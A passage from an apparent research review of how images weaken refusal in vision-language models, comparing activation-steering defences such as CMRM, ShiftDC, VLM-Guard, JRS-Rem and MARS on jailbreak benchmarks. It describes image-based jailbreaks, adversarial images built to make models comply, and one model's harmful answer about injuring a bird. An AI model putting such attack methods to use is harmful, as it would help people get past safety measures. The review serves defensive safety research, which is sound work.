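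The share of requests inside the boundary and the share the model refused are never more than 13 percentage points apart. That's a good match for a boundary estimated from only 20 safe inputs, and it links a request's position to the model's behavior more closely than a probe does. But similar shares don't prove that the requests inside the boundary are the ones the model refused. The 0.01% for LLaVA-NeXT looks like an error, since one request out of 972 would be 0.1%.

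*MMAligner* gives two reasons for LLaVA's low share on text: the model refuses only 41.6% of these requests, and the boundary, set by a median over 20 inputs, is slightly strict. The second reason can't hold for every model, because in Qwen2.5-VL and Llama the boundary is too lenient, with more text requests inside it than the model refuses.

For Qwen2.5-VL, the share of harmful requests inside the refusal boundary falls by 49 points when the requests include images. The image boundary comes from image inputs, so a uniform offset between text and images wouldn't cause this fall if it moved harmful requests and the point of refusal equally. Harmful image requests must therefore lie closer to harmless ones, relative to the shift needed to trigger a refusal. The paper describes them as being on the wrong side of a "text-derived" boundary, but only the boundary's direction comes from text.

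The method also shows that the text direction still triggers refusal when an image is present. But the inputs in step 3 are harmless, so a refusal there doesn't show that the model can detect harm in an image.

### Safe and harmful images that both point towards refusal

D'Incà and colleagues asked newer models to caption safe and harmful images. They then measured the cosine similarity between each image's hidden state and a refusal direction taken from text. In Gemma 3, the similarity was high and nearly equal for both kinds of image. Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 separated the two kinds only slightly better.

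The researchers then averaged the hidden states for plain images of random colors and subtracted this average from every image's hidden state. Harmful images now lay towards refused text and safe images towards accepted text, and the separation between the two groups increased in all three models.

A high similarity didn't mean that Gemma was about to refuse. Without any intervention, it refused only 0.1% of the safe images and 18.2% of the harmful ones. D'Incà and colleagues' first measurement used raw hidden states, so its zero point is a vector of zeros, which has no special connection to refusal. Even harmless text could score above zero. Zou and colleagues instead measured each image request relative to its own caption version, and *MMAligner* measures relative to the average safe image request.

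Some invented numbers show how all three results could be true of the same model:

| Point on the scale | Score along the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless text | 10 |
| Safe image | 13 |
| Harmful image | 14 |
| Refusal boundary | 17 |
| Harmful text | 20 |

Replacing the caption with an image lowers the harmful request's score from 20 to 14, away from refusal, as Zou and colleagues found. The request also falls short of the boundary, as harmful image requests usually do in *MMAligner*'s LLaVA models. But the safe request moves towards refusal, from 10 to 13, so the two image requests have almost the same score, well above zero, as in Gemma.

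Subtracting an average lowers both images' scores equally, so the gap between them stays at 1. But it can also shorten the hidden states, and cosine similarity divides each score by that length. In the same example, if the raw states have length 100, the similarities are 0.13 and 0.14. If the colored images have an average score of 13.5 and subtracting their average leaves states of length 5, the similarities become −0.1 and 0.1. The raw states already contained the information that separates the images, but a large component common to all images made it look negligible. Near-zero separation in the raw states is therefore poor evidence that Gemma can't tell safe images from harmful ones.

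The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since D'Incà and colleagues found low separation in the raw states across layers. The task may matter more, because they only asked models to caption a picture, while the other two studies used requests for harmful help.

The model's generation could also matter. Zou and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, both much older than Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. Zhang and colleagues regard the opposite effects of blank images on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B as a real difference between models. They also tested three generations of Qwen models on harmless requests that sound harmful. Adding a blank image raised refusals by 8 points in the oldest, 1 point in the next and 28 points in the newest, and only the last increase was statistically significant. So images may push some newer models towards refusal. But these tests measured only the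 models' answers, and the studies of hidden states differed in both method and models.

In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and used a more meaningful zero point. They placed image requests on a scale where 0 is the average for harmless text and 1 is the average for harmful text. In Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B, benign requests with images stayed near 0. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that images push every request close to refusal in Qwen3-VL, which D'Incà and colleagues also measured.

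Shayegani and colleagues also kept the image and question the same and changed only whether the model had to answer in words or mark the answer in the picture with a point or a box. Harmful requests for a point or box lay near 0, while the same requests for an answer in words spread further towards 1. The models also refused requests for a point or box less often. On a set of benign images with harmful questions, VisionReasoner refused 41.0% of the requests for words and 3.9% of the requests for a point or box. The position of a request therefore depends on the kind of answer it calls for as well as on the image.

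### Why position doesn't establish cause

Hidden states at the last token of the prompt are poor evidence of why a model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that in text models, these states mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A harmful image request may therefore lie close to accepted requests simply because the model is about to accept it. The model could have failed to detect the harm, or it could have detected the harm and still not refused.

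VisionReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, shows that the second kind of failure happens. On a test of social stereotypes, its reasoning favored refusing 64.5% of the harmful requests for a point or box, yet the model marked a target in over 99% of them. A low refusal score before the answer wouldn't have shown that the model could recognize the problem.

A third factor, such as indirect wording, could also shift the hidden state and make the model more willing to answer, even if the shift itself had no effect on the answer. The requests that models answered in Zou and colleagues' study may also have differed from the refused ones in topic or explicitness.

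*Compositional Unalignment* found directions in the hidden states that identify harmful combinations of image and text almost perfectly but do not control whether the model refuses them.

To test whether the shift causes the failure, researchers have to remove it from harmful image requests and see whether the model starts to refuse them while still answering harmless ones. Zou et al. went on to do this. Xu et al. and D'Incà et al. changed the hidden states of harmful images in other ways.

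## Steering experiments that remove the shift an image causes

If an image weakens refusal by shifting the model's hidden states for a request, reversing that shift should make the model refuse again. Several groups have tried this with activation steering, and unsafe answers usually became much rarer. Their methods differ in how they estimate the shift, especially whether they need a written description of the image. This difference matters because a model that refuses after receiving a description may only be refusing the text.

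### Adding a caption's hidden states to the image

Xu and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind to find out why refusal fails, using their pairs of harmful photos and captions. At a given layer, they averaged the hidden states of the caption's tokens and added the average to every image token:

iₖ ← iₖ + mean(t₁, …, tₘ)

Here iₖ is the hidden state of the k-th image token, and t₁ to tₘ are the hidden states of the caption's tokens. The researchers made this change five layers at a time in the same three models as before. The models defended against more of the harmful photos, and the gain was largest at the layers where apology words first rise for harmful text. Those layers can apparently produce a refusal for an image if their input is close enough to text.

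The experiment doesn't show what "close enough" means. The added average contains both what all text tokens have in common and the meaning of that particular caption, including words such as "gun". Adding the average from a harmless photo's caption instead would help separate the two. If the model still refused the request with the gun image, a general shift towards text would be enough to cause refusal. If it didn't, the refusals probably came from the caption's words.

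The scoring can also overstate the defense, since a model too disrupted to describe the photo would have counted as defending against it. Disruption could account for part of the gain, though it doesn't easily explain on its own why some layers mattered more than others.

### Subtracting the effect of a blank image

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, proposed a method that needs no caption. They call it Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation, or CMRM. It treats the hidden state of an image request as the state the model ideally should have, plus a disturbance that any image would cause. A blank or corrupted image carries no useful content, so it gives an estimate of the disturbance alone:

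h ← h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

The three hidden states come from the same request with its real image, with no image (h_text), and with a blank image (h_blank). A blank image shifts the hidden state by h_blank − h_text, so subtracting this shift should cancel the disturbance and keep what the real image contributed. The strength α is usually 1.

CMRM has two versions. One computes h_text − h_blank separately for each request. The other collects these differences over a dataset and uses their first principal component, the axis along which they vary most, as a fixed vector for each layer. Both change only the last token's hidden state, and they work best when applied at every layer.

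Liu and colleagues' derivation gives the formula above, but their final update subtracts h_text − h_blank, which has the opposite sign and would push the request further from text. The published version has the same mismatch. The derivation matches their stated aim and their plots, in which CMRM moves image requests closer to text. Anyone repeating the dataset version would also have to choose a sign and a length for the vector, because a principal component doesn't determine either.

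The main test used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious requests paired with harmless images. The table gives the share of answers that a language model classified as unsafe.

| Model | Text only | With image | CMRM, dataset | CMRM, single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.9% | 61.5% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.7% | 31.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 4.1% | 57.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

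CMRM brought all three models close to their text-only rates. But in VLSafe the text states the harmful request in full, and the image is secondary. The experiment therefore shows that CMRM can preserve text refusal when an image is present, but not that the model will refuse harm that appears only in the image. The CMRM vector doesn't describe what the image contains.

A second test paired 330 text jailbreaks with ordinary photos. LLaVA 7B's unsafe rate fell from 21.5% to 8.3% with the dataset vector and to 4.6% with the single-request version. A dataset vector computed from VLSafe alone lowered the rate to 6.1%, so the estimated shift isn't specific to one collection of prompts.

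Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, LLaVA 7B dropped from 68.0% to about 66% with either version, while the 13B model lost less than a point. These scores don't measure over-refusal. In one sample, LLaVA was asked how to hurt people with skis. With the dataset version, it gave advice on skiing safely. With the single-request version at full strength, it answered, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." Neither answer is unsafe, but the second looks more like confusion than refusal. At a strength of 0.7, the single-request version produced a clear refusal.

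*Two Birds, One Projection* (2026) similarly reports that a dummy image causes a consistent bias, concentrated in a few directions, that harms visual reasoning as well as safety. The method corrects this bias by projecting the model's features while the model runs.

### Checking against a random vector

Any large change to a hidden state might disturb the model enough to stop it from complying. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested this possibility with random vectors. They averaged the directions in which harmless images shift requests, then subtracted that average direction at a single layer:

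h ← h − ‖h_benign − h_text‖ d

Here d is the average direction, scaled to length one. The factor in front of it is the size of the shift a harmless image causes for the same prompt. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same size.

At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5 7B, the refusal rate on 63 jailbreak prompts with an image was 15.9%. Subtracting the average shift caused by an image raised it to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector left it at 15.9%. Subtracting the image direction raised refusal more than subtracting a random one in 13 of 15 cases (five models, three layers each), and the difference was larger at later layers. This is good evidence that the direction of the subtracted vector matters.

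The size of the effect depends heavily on how one counts refusals. The figures above come from checking the start of each answer against a list of phrases. When Yin and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead, the average gain across the 15 cases shrank from 41 points to 8. The judge already counted 81% to 95% of the unsteered answers as refusals, partly because it included deflections that contain no stock phrase. The image direction still outperformed the random vector in 13 of the 15 cases.

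The audit's "CMRM-like" direction comes from refused and accepted text requests, so it isn't the vector that Liu and colleagues defined. The average image shift is closer to CMRM. Yin and colleagues kept only prompts that the model refused without an image, so the text alone was enough to trigger refusal, as in VLSafe.

### Removing only the part that affects safety

CMRM's correction contains everything that a blank image changes, whether or not it has to do with safety. Zou and colleagues designed ShiftDC to remove less. It also compares the image with a caption instead of a blank, so it can deal with harm that the user's words don't mention. For each request, it works as follows:

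1. The model writes a caption for the image, with the user's request in view.
2. A second run replaces the image with the caption and records the last token's hidden state, h_caption. The shift is m = h_image − h_caption.
3. ShiftDC finds the part of m that lies along s, the direction from unsafe to safe text, and subtracts it:

h ← h_image − ((m·s) / ‖s‖²) s

A small example shows why it leaves the rest of the shift in place. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first measures how safe the request looks, with negative values for requests that look harmful, and the second represents visual detail. Let s = (2, 0). A harmful request has the hidden state (−3, 1) with a caption and (1, 5) with the image, so the image makes it look safe.

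The shift is m = (1, 5) − (−3, 1) = (4, 4). Its dot product with s is 8, and ‖s‖² is 4, so the part along s is 2s = (4, 0). Subtracting that part from (1, 5) gives (−3, 5), so the request looks harmful again and keeps its visual detail. Subtracting all of m would give (−3, 1), the caption's own hidden state, and the model would lose whatever the caption left out.

The example also shows how much ShiftDC relies on the caption. The corrected state has the same safety score as the caption, −3. The two scores always match at the first corrected layer, because subtracting the part of m along s replaces the image request's position on that axis with the caption's. If the caption had left out the danger and its state had been (2, 1), the correction would have moved the image request to (2, 5), making it look even safer than before.

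Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on five models using MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. For images of written keywords, ShiftDC lowered the average success rate by 27 to 30 percentage points in every model. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the rate fell from 69.3% to 39.7% on these images and from 62.4% to 8.5% on FigStep's pictures of written instructions.

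The 39.7% is high mainly because the benchmark includes political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. LLaVA answers 82% to 97% of these requests even when they are posed as text. ShiftDC changed the rate by no more than about 2 points in four of these five categories, as expected from a method that can only restore refusals the backbone already makes.

ShiftDC hardly changed ordinary performance. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, LLaVA scored 30.4 with ShiftDC and 30.5 without it. Qwen-VL's score fell the most, from 40.9 to 39.7.

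Zou and colleagues also asked the models whether requests were harmful. ShiftDC raised their accuracy on image requests to about the level for text requests. Zhao and colleagues used a similar question to separate harmfulness from refusal, and the result suggests that ShiftDC does more than make the model apologize. On harmless datasets, the share of requests wrongly called harmful rose by at most 1.6 points, but these datasets contained general-purpose questions, not harmless requests that sound dangerous.

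The choice of layers also matters. Correcting every layer gave the worst results, and correcting only the last ten also worked poorly. Starting in the middle worked best, and the LLaVA example in Zou and colleagues' released code corrects layers 10 to 31. CMRM did best when it changed all 32 layers, so the two methods give conflicting evidence about where the damage occurs. They also use different vectors and different kinds of requests, either of which could explain the discrepancy.

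### Projecting onto the backbone's own safety directions

*VLM-GUARD* (2025) doesn't measure the image's shift at all. It gets its directions from the safety-trained language backbone, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions in text. It subtracts the harmless hidden states from the harmful ones in pairs and finds the main directions of difference, which form the rows of a matrix V. It then removes the part of the hidden state that lies along them:

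h′ = h − hVᵀV

In the two-number example, this projection would turn both the image request (1, 5) and a harmless request at (3, 5) into (0, 5). It erases the safety score instead of correcting it, so it can't by itself make a model refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones.

A second step has to do that work:

h* = h + αg(hVᵀV)

The gate g is 1 if the last token's hidden state has a positive score along the first harm direction, and 0 otherwise. When g is 1, the method strengthens the harmful component by an amount set by α. This step has to use the hidden state from before the projection, because the projection removes the component along V. The paper's text describes the step as a move opposite to the safety direction, while its formula adds the component, which makes sense if V points towards harm.

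The gate has a weakness if images make harmful requests look safe. The request at (1, 5) is on the safe side, so its harm score is negative and the gate would stay closed. The method would fail on the requests that the image had moved furthest.

The reported experiments tested VLM-Guard on LLaVA-1.5 7B with sets of 100 harmful requests, and the safety classifier LlamaGuard judged whether the attacks succeeded. Attaching a blank image to text requests raised the attack success rate from 15% to 34%, and VLM-Guard cut it to 6%. On requests that needed both the image and the text, VLM-Guard cut the rate from 72% to 6%.

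VLM-Guard also cut the rate on plain text from 15% to 4%. Plain text has no image shift to remove, so the method must also strengthen refusal in general. A reminder in the prompt to answer responsibly reduced the 72% rate to 10%, nearly as far as steering did.

The only check on answer quality was perplexity, which measures how predictable the wording is to another language model. Perplexity stayed close to its original level, so the answers were probably fluent. But a fluent refusal of a harmless question would also pass this check, and the experiments included no tests of harmless requests or ordinary image tasks.

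### Does a caption transfer refusal or only put text back?

An objection to ShiftDC is that it doesn't require refusal to work on the image itself. The model captioned the image, the backbone evaluated the caption, and ShiftDC copied the result into the hidden state of the image request. The same objection applies to the experiment by Xu and colleagues, who added the caption's hidden states directly.

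A baseline from Zou and colleagues somewhat supports this. They adapted ECSO, an earlier method that captions an image when the model judges its own first answer unsafe. Their version skips that judgment and replaces every image with its caption. The table gives LLaVA-1.5 7B's attack success rates, averaged equally over the eight MM-SafetyBench categories with clear-cut harm, such as fraud and hate speech. When the same requests were given as plain text, the rate was 22%.

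| Image | Unmodified | Caption instead of image | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| Written keywords | 53% | 13% | 10% |
| Picture with written keywords | 53% | 19% | 10% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a caption. ShiftDC does somewhat better, especially when the image contains both a picture and text, but its clearer advantage is on ordinary tasks. Replacing images with captions reduced LLaVA's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 25.4, and ShiftDC avoided almost all of this loss.

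With either method, the model also did better than it did on the plain text requests. Restoring its reaction to the original text can't explain that improvement. The model sees the request when it writes each caption, so the caption may state a danger more explicitly than the original question did, which would make it easier for the backbone to refuse.

ShiftDC uses a caption written by the same model, so no outside system has to identify, for example, a bomb in the image. If the model can describe the bomb and then refuse the description, it already had both abilities and only failed to connect them. Connecting them through a caption may be good enough for a developer who wants fewer harmful answers. It is weaker evidence that the image's own hidden states can reach the refusal mechanism, because the caption can bypass them.

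A mismatched caption would show the difference. If a researcher gave ShiftDC a picture of a bomb with a caption about a cake, the formula would give the request the caption's safety score. The model would then probably comply, unless the remaining visual detail made it refuse.

Methods without captions avoid the objection, but many of their tests put the harm in the text.

| Method | Caption | Extra runs per request | Where the harm was in the tests |
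|---|---|---|---|
| Addition by Xu and colleagues | Yes | One, to read the caption | Image |
| CMRM, dataset | No | None | Text |
| CMRM, single request | No | Two | Text |
| ShiftDC | Yes | Two, including writing the caption | Image |
| VLM-Guard | No | None | Text, or text and image together |
| JRS-Rem | No | Two | Text in some tests, image in others |

JRS-Rem, the last method in the table, comes from *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. It resembles ShiftDC but compares the image request with the same words and no image:

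h ← h_image − ((h_image − h_text)·d) d

The unit vector d points from image requests that the model refused toward those that jailbroke it. JRS-Rem makes the correction only if the cosine similarity between the image's shift and d is above 0.2. Jailbreaks usually score above 0.3 and harmless requests below 0.1, so JRS-Rem leaves most harmless requests unchanged. With JRS-Rem, LLaVA's score on MM-Vet fell by only half a point, and its ScienceQA score stayed the same.

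The most relevant tests replace the harmful words with a phrase such as "perform this activity" and put the harm in a picture with written keywords, so the version without the image contains nothing harmful. JRS-Rem still reduced LLaVA's attack success rate from 67.2% to 19.1% on MM-SafetyBench and from 67.0% to 35.3% on HADES. Two other models ended with rates between 3.6% and 12.9%. Steering can therefore reduce harmful answers to image requests without a caption.

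It is still unclear how the steering works. Because d contrasts jailbreaks with refusals, removing it may push the model directly towards refusing. In the opposite experiment, adding d to harmful requests that LLaVA had refused turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks, so the direction does affect the outcome. The researchers who proposed d argue that models recognize the harm in an image request but fail to act on it, whereas Zou and colleagues argue that the image makes the request look safe.

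The two sides relied mostly on different kinds of requests. The evidence that models recognize harmful requests comes mainly from requests with openly harmful text, where refused, jailbroken and harmless requests formed distinct groups in the hidden states and many jailbroken answers included safety warnings. Zou and colleagues studied requests whose harm was in the image and found that the model had trouble telling safe requests from unsafe ones. In the JRS-Rem paper's tests, CMRM and ShiftDC both did much worse on some of the openly harmful requests, so a correction that works for one kind of request may not work for the other.

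## Steering experiments that add a refusal direction taken from text

Subtracting the shift that an image causes can at best return a request to where its text version would lie. Other methods push the request further by adding a refusal direction computed from text, so they need no harmful images. The main risk is over-refusal, which D'Incà and colleagues tried to limit with MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), published in June 2026.

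### Doubling the refusal score

Before building MARS, D'Incà and colleagues tried a simpler change at one layer at a time:

h ← h + α(h·d)d

Here d is the refusal direction for that layer, scaled to length one. The researchers computed it from 100 harmful and 100 harmless text requests, keeping only the harmful ones the model refused and the harmless ones it accepted. The product h·d is the request's score along d. With α = 1 the change doubles this score, which moves the request towards refusal if the score is positive and away from refusal if it is negative.

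The researchers asked Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 to caption images from ViSU, a set of 5,000 pairs of safe and harmful images. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". At the great majority of layers, the steered models refused harmful images more often than safe ones. A direction computed from text alone can therefore selectively affect how a model treats images.

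The steering was not reliably selective, though. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images. Gemma's hidden states tend to score above zero along d whatever the image shows, and doubling a positive score always pushes towards refusal, which probably explains this result.

A larger α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL refuse more harmful images, but also more safe ones, and it lowered their accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. Gemma's safety was already getting worse at α = 2.

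### How MARS decides when to push and how far

MARS changes the hidden states at a single layer, and only for some requests. It works as follows:

1. Show the model plain images of random colors and average their hidden states. Call this average n.
2. For a new request, subtract the average: c = h − n.
3. Compute the centered score c·d. If it is zero or negative, leave the request alone.
4. If it is positive, measure the distance from c to the average accepted text request and to the average refused one, both also centered. Let r be the shorter distance.
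5. Push the request that far towards refusal: h ← h + rd.

The colored images represent what all images have in common. D'Incà and colleagues chose them because they have visual structure but no meaning, so subtracting their average shouldn't remove anything related to safety. The centered score equals h·d − n·d, so centering only sets the threshold for the decision in step 3, and MARS pushes an image towards refusal if it scores higher along d than the colored images do on average. *VLM-GUARD* also used a text direction and a gate at zero, but didn't adjust the zero point for images.

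The distance r is meant to keep the hidden state within the region that the text examples cover, since a larger push might move it somewhere the model can't handle. MARS applies the push to every token of the prompt and to the first token of the answer, which largely determines how the answer continues. MARS needs no extra run of the model for each request.

The layer also has to be chosen without harmful images. D'Incà and colleagues scored each layer by combining three measures: how closely d matches a direction computed from a separate set of text requests, how often a request lies nearer to the correct average (refused or accepted), and how far harmless requests lie on the accepting side of the midpoint between the two averages. The highest-scoring layers ranged from 22 to 26 across five models. The earlier test had produced the most refusals of harmful images at different layers, 16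 in Qwen3-VL and 31 in Gemma.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the refusal direction is d = (1, 0), so a request's score is its first number. The colored images average n = (4, 1). After centering, the average accepted text request lies at (−2, 0) and the average refused one at (3, 1).

| | Safe image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (3.5, 2) | (5, 2) |
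| Score before centering | 3.5 | 5 |
| Centered state | (−0.5, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Score after centering | −0.5 | 1 |
| Hidden state after MARS | (3.5, 2) | (7, 2) |

Before centering, both scores are positive, so a method with its gate at zero would steer both images. Doubling the scores, as in the earlier test, would move the safe image to (7, 2) and the harmful one to (10, 2). After centering, only the harmful image has a positive score. Its centered state (1, 1) is at a distance of √10 (about 3.2) from the accepted average and 2 from the refused average. MARS therefore moves it by 2, from (5, 2) to (7, 2).

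The size of the push doesn't depend on how far the score is above zero. Suppose another safe image has the hidden state (4.1, 2), so its centered score is only 0.1. Its centered state (0.1, 1) is about 2.3 from the accepted average and 2.9 from the refused one, so MARS pushes it by 2.3, which is further than it pushed the harmful image. Because a borderline image gets either no push or a full one, small errors in the threshold can cause refusals.

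### Refusal of harmful and safe images

The table gives refusal rates for captioning ViSU images.

| Model | Safe | Safe, with MARS | Harmful | Harmful, with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 1.3% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% | 10.3% | 11.2% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 14.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% | 0.6% | 22.9% | 51.1% |

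MARS raised refusal of harmful images by 25 to 68 percentage points and refusal of safe images by at most 10. This is strong evidence that a text direction can produce selective refusal of images. Refusals of safe images would still matter in ordinary use, where most images are harmless. If one image in 100 were harmful, InternVL with MARS would refuse more than 14 safe images for every harmful one, and Qwen3-VL with MARS would refuse almost three.

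In the ViSU test, the model only has to describe images, so refusing more of the harmful ones doesn't necessarily make it better. The HADES tests are closer to requests for harmful help. D'Incà and colleagues replaced the harmful instructions in HADES with neutral questions about how to perform the activity in the image, so that only the image was harmful. They also reported refusal rates for the original instructions, which show how much the neutral wording reduced refusal.

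| Model | Openly harmful text | Neutral text | Neutral text, with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 85.7% | 17.9% | 59.2% |
| Molmo2 | 89.4% | 17.2% | 95.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 94.7% | 62.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.5% | 65.3% | 99.5% |

(The paper also gives a figure of 92.0% for Molmo2 with MARS.)

In four of the five models, MARS raised the refusal rate above the rate for openly harmful text. Extending text refusal to images would not push it past that rate, so MARS must also make these models more inclined to refuse in general. HADES can't be used to measure how often they would refuse harmless requests, because it contains none, and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

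InternVL's result also shows a weakness of counting refusal phrases. Of its answers, 88.3% contained a refusal phrase, but the classifier Llama Guard judged only 79.8% safe. Llama Guard therefore judged at least 8.5% of the answers unsafe even though they contained a refusal phrase. InternVL may have apologized and then answered anyway, or Llama Guard may have made mistakes, since it takes only text and was given the harmful instruction in place of the image.

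On MM-SafetyBench, gains ranged from 9 points for Gemma to 42 for Molmo2. D'Incà and colleagues also compared MARS with AdaSteer, a method for text models that, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes it, adjusts the strength of steering using both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. AdaSteer has no correction for images. On ViSU, it raised refusal of harmful images by less than 5 points in every model. On MM-SafetyBench, it raised Qwen3.5's refusal rate from 45.2% to 80.0%, slightly more than MARS did. A text method can therefore work on some image requests without any correction. MM-SafetyBench's requests may be closer to the text AdaSteer was built for, because they ask for instructions while ViSU's ask only for a caption.

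D'Incà and colleagues also tested MARS on LLaVA-1.5 13B. The model refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text requests, so they had to compute its refusal direction from those 33. MARS still raised the model's refusal rate by 32 points on HADES and 28 points on ViSU, from almost zero in both cases.

### Videos

Video-SafetyBench pairs 2,264 videos, most of which show something harmful, with innocently worded text. D'Incà and colleagues built MARS without videos, but it still raised refusal in all four models they tested.

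| Model | Unmodified | With MARS |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 28.8% | 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 26.2% | 78.2% |

InternVL's small gain is hard to explain. MARS raised the same model's refusal of harmful images to 70.4%, but with MARS the model refused no more than 22% of videos in any of the 13 categories. The average of still, plain-colored images may be a poor zero point for InternVL's videos, in which case the gate would rarely open. The benchmark measures only refusal of unsafe requests, so any increase in refusals of harmless videos is unknown.

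One user asked how to put a bird in the condition shown in a video. Without MARS, Molmo2 explained how to wrap thin wire around the bird's neck and chest. With MARS, it declined to help harm animals and added that the bird appeared to be in distress. The text direction contains no information about birds, so the model must have taken that detail from the video. This fits the idea that the model had the relevant information all along, but it doesn't prove that the model had recognized the harm before steering. A model that has just begun an apology will go on to generate a reason for it, as Gemma did when steering made it warn about yoga.

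### What each step contributes

D'Incà and colleagues removed parts of MARS one at a time. Centering mattered most for safe images.

| Model | Safe, MARS | Safe, no centering | Harmful, MARS | Harmful, no centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.3% | 4.0% | 43.3% | 26.4% |
| Molmo2 | 7.3% | 99.2% | 68.1% | 97.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.3% | 63.9% | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.2% | 14.8% | 78.5% | 97.9% |
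| Qwen3.5 | 0.6% | 5.3% | 51.1% | 66.4% |

Without centering, Molmo2 refused nearly every image, so the steering was strong enough to make it refuse almost anything. The full method was selective because it chose which images to steer based on each image's score along the text refusal direction. Since this score separates harmful from safe images fairly well, some information about harm must already be present along that direction, though too weakly to make the model refuse.

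The pattern is different in the two Qwen models. In Qwen3-VL, the gap in refusal rate between harmful and safe images was 83 points without centering and 76 points with it. Centering reduced refusals of both harmful and safe images, as raising a threshold would, but it didn't make the method better at telling them apart. It may still be worth losing some refusals of harmful images, given how common harmless images are.

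Eight colored images worked nearly as well as the usual 128. With eight, Qwen3-VL refused 77.8% of harmful images and 2.0% of safe ones. This supports the idea that the method needs only a rough estimate of what images have in common.

Removing the gate hardly changed refusal rates but lowered MMMU-Pro accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Without the gate, MARS pushes images with negative scores further towards acceptance. The models would have captioned most of these images anyway, so refusal rates hardly changed, but the needless push seems to have harmed the models' other abilities.

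The results depended heavily on which layers were steered. Steering every layer cut refusal of harmful images to below 1% in Gemma and Molmo2 and halved InternVL's accuracy on MMMU-Pro. MARS steers a single layer, chosen partly by how well it separates harmful from harmless text. When the researchers dropped that measure, MARS selected a different layer for Molmo2, and refusal of harmful images fell from 68.1% to 12.3%. A developer with no harmful images to test on wouldn't notice this failure.

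These ablations don't include a random vector as a control. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) ran this control for a different kind of refusal in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They used harmless questions that the image can't answer, and computed a direction from the questions the model had declined and those it had tried to answer. Adding this direction without a gate raised refusal by 1 to 15 points in three models. Where they ran controls, the increase was 5 to 12 points larger than with either a random vector or one computed after shuffling the labels.

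None of the three models refused any of 704 simple requests to describe an image, and their scores on MMMU, the benchmark that MMMU-Pro builds on, hardly changed. So steering doesn't always cause over-refusal, at least when the steering is modest and the harmless requests are easy. But this direction came from questions about images, so the result provides little evidence about directions taken from text.

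### The cost to ordinary questions

With MARS, four of the five models kept almost exactly their original MMMU scores. The exception was Qwen3.5, which fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, but the drop on MMMU is about a quarter of the model's original score.

When the gate in MARS stays closed, the model's answer doesn't change, because the researchers generated all answers without randomness. A fall of 12.6 points therefore means that the gate opened on at least 12.6% of the exam questions. Yet the same model refused only 0.6% of the safe ViSU images, so a low refusal rate on safe captions doesn't guarantee that the gate will stay closed for other harmless tasks.

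The four good results are also limited because exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so they don't show how MARS handles a harmless request that does, such as a question about sharpening a kitchen knife in a photo. D'Incà and colleagues didn't test a set of harmless requests designed to sound harmful, which are the requests steering would be most likely to make a model wrongly refuse.

In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted models to answer questions on permitted subjects and refuse all others. To get a strong refusal vector, they compared hidden states for the same question with and without the word "Sorry" after it, then trained a small network to steer towards refusal. Without any protection for permitted questions, the model refused 95.0% of forbidden questions but also 97.0% of permitted ones.

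They then trained the network to leave permitted questions alone, which reduced refusals of those questions to 0.5% while refusals of forbidden questions stayed at 95.0%. But this training required labeled examples of both kinds of question, and the network is an external detector. MARS needs neither labeled examples nor an external detector because it uses a score that the model already computes, which may also be why it is less precise.

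### Directions taken from adversarial images

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, argued that steering vectors computed from text are a poor match for images. Their method, ASTRA, takes its vectors from adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with small pixel changes calculated to make a model comply with harmful requests. They built it as follows:

1. Create 16 adversarial images.
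2. For each image, hide random sets of image tokens 96 times and record how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Sure".
3. Fit a linear model to these results and pick the 15 tokens that contribute most to the jailbreak.
4. Subtract the hidden state with those tokens hidden from the hidden state with the whole image. The average of these differences is v.

While the model answers, ASTRA subtracts some of v from each new token:

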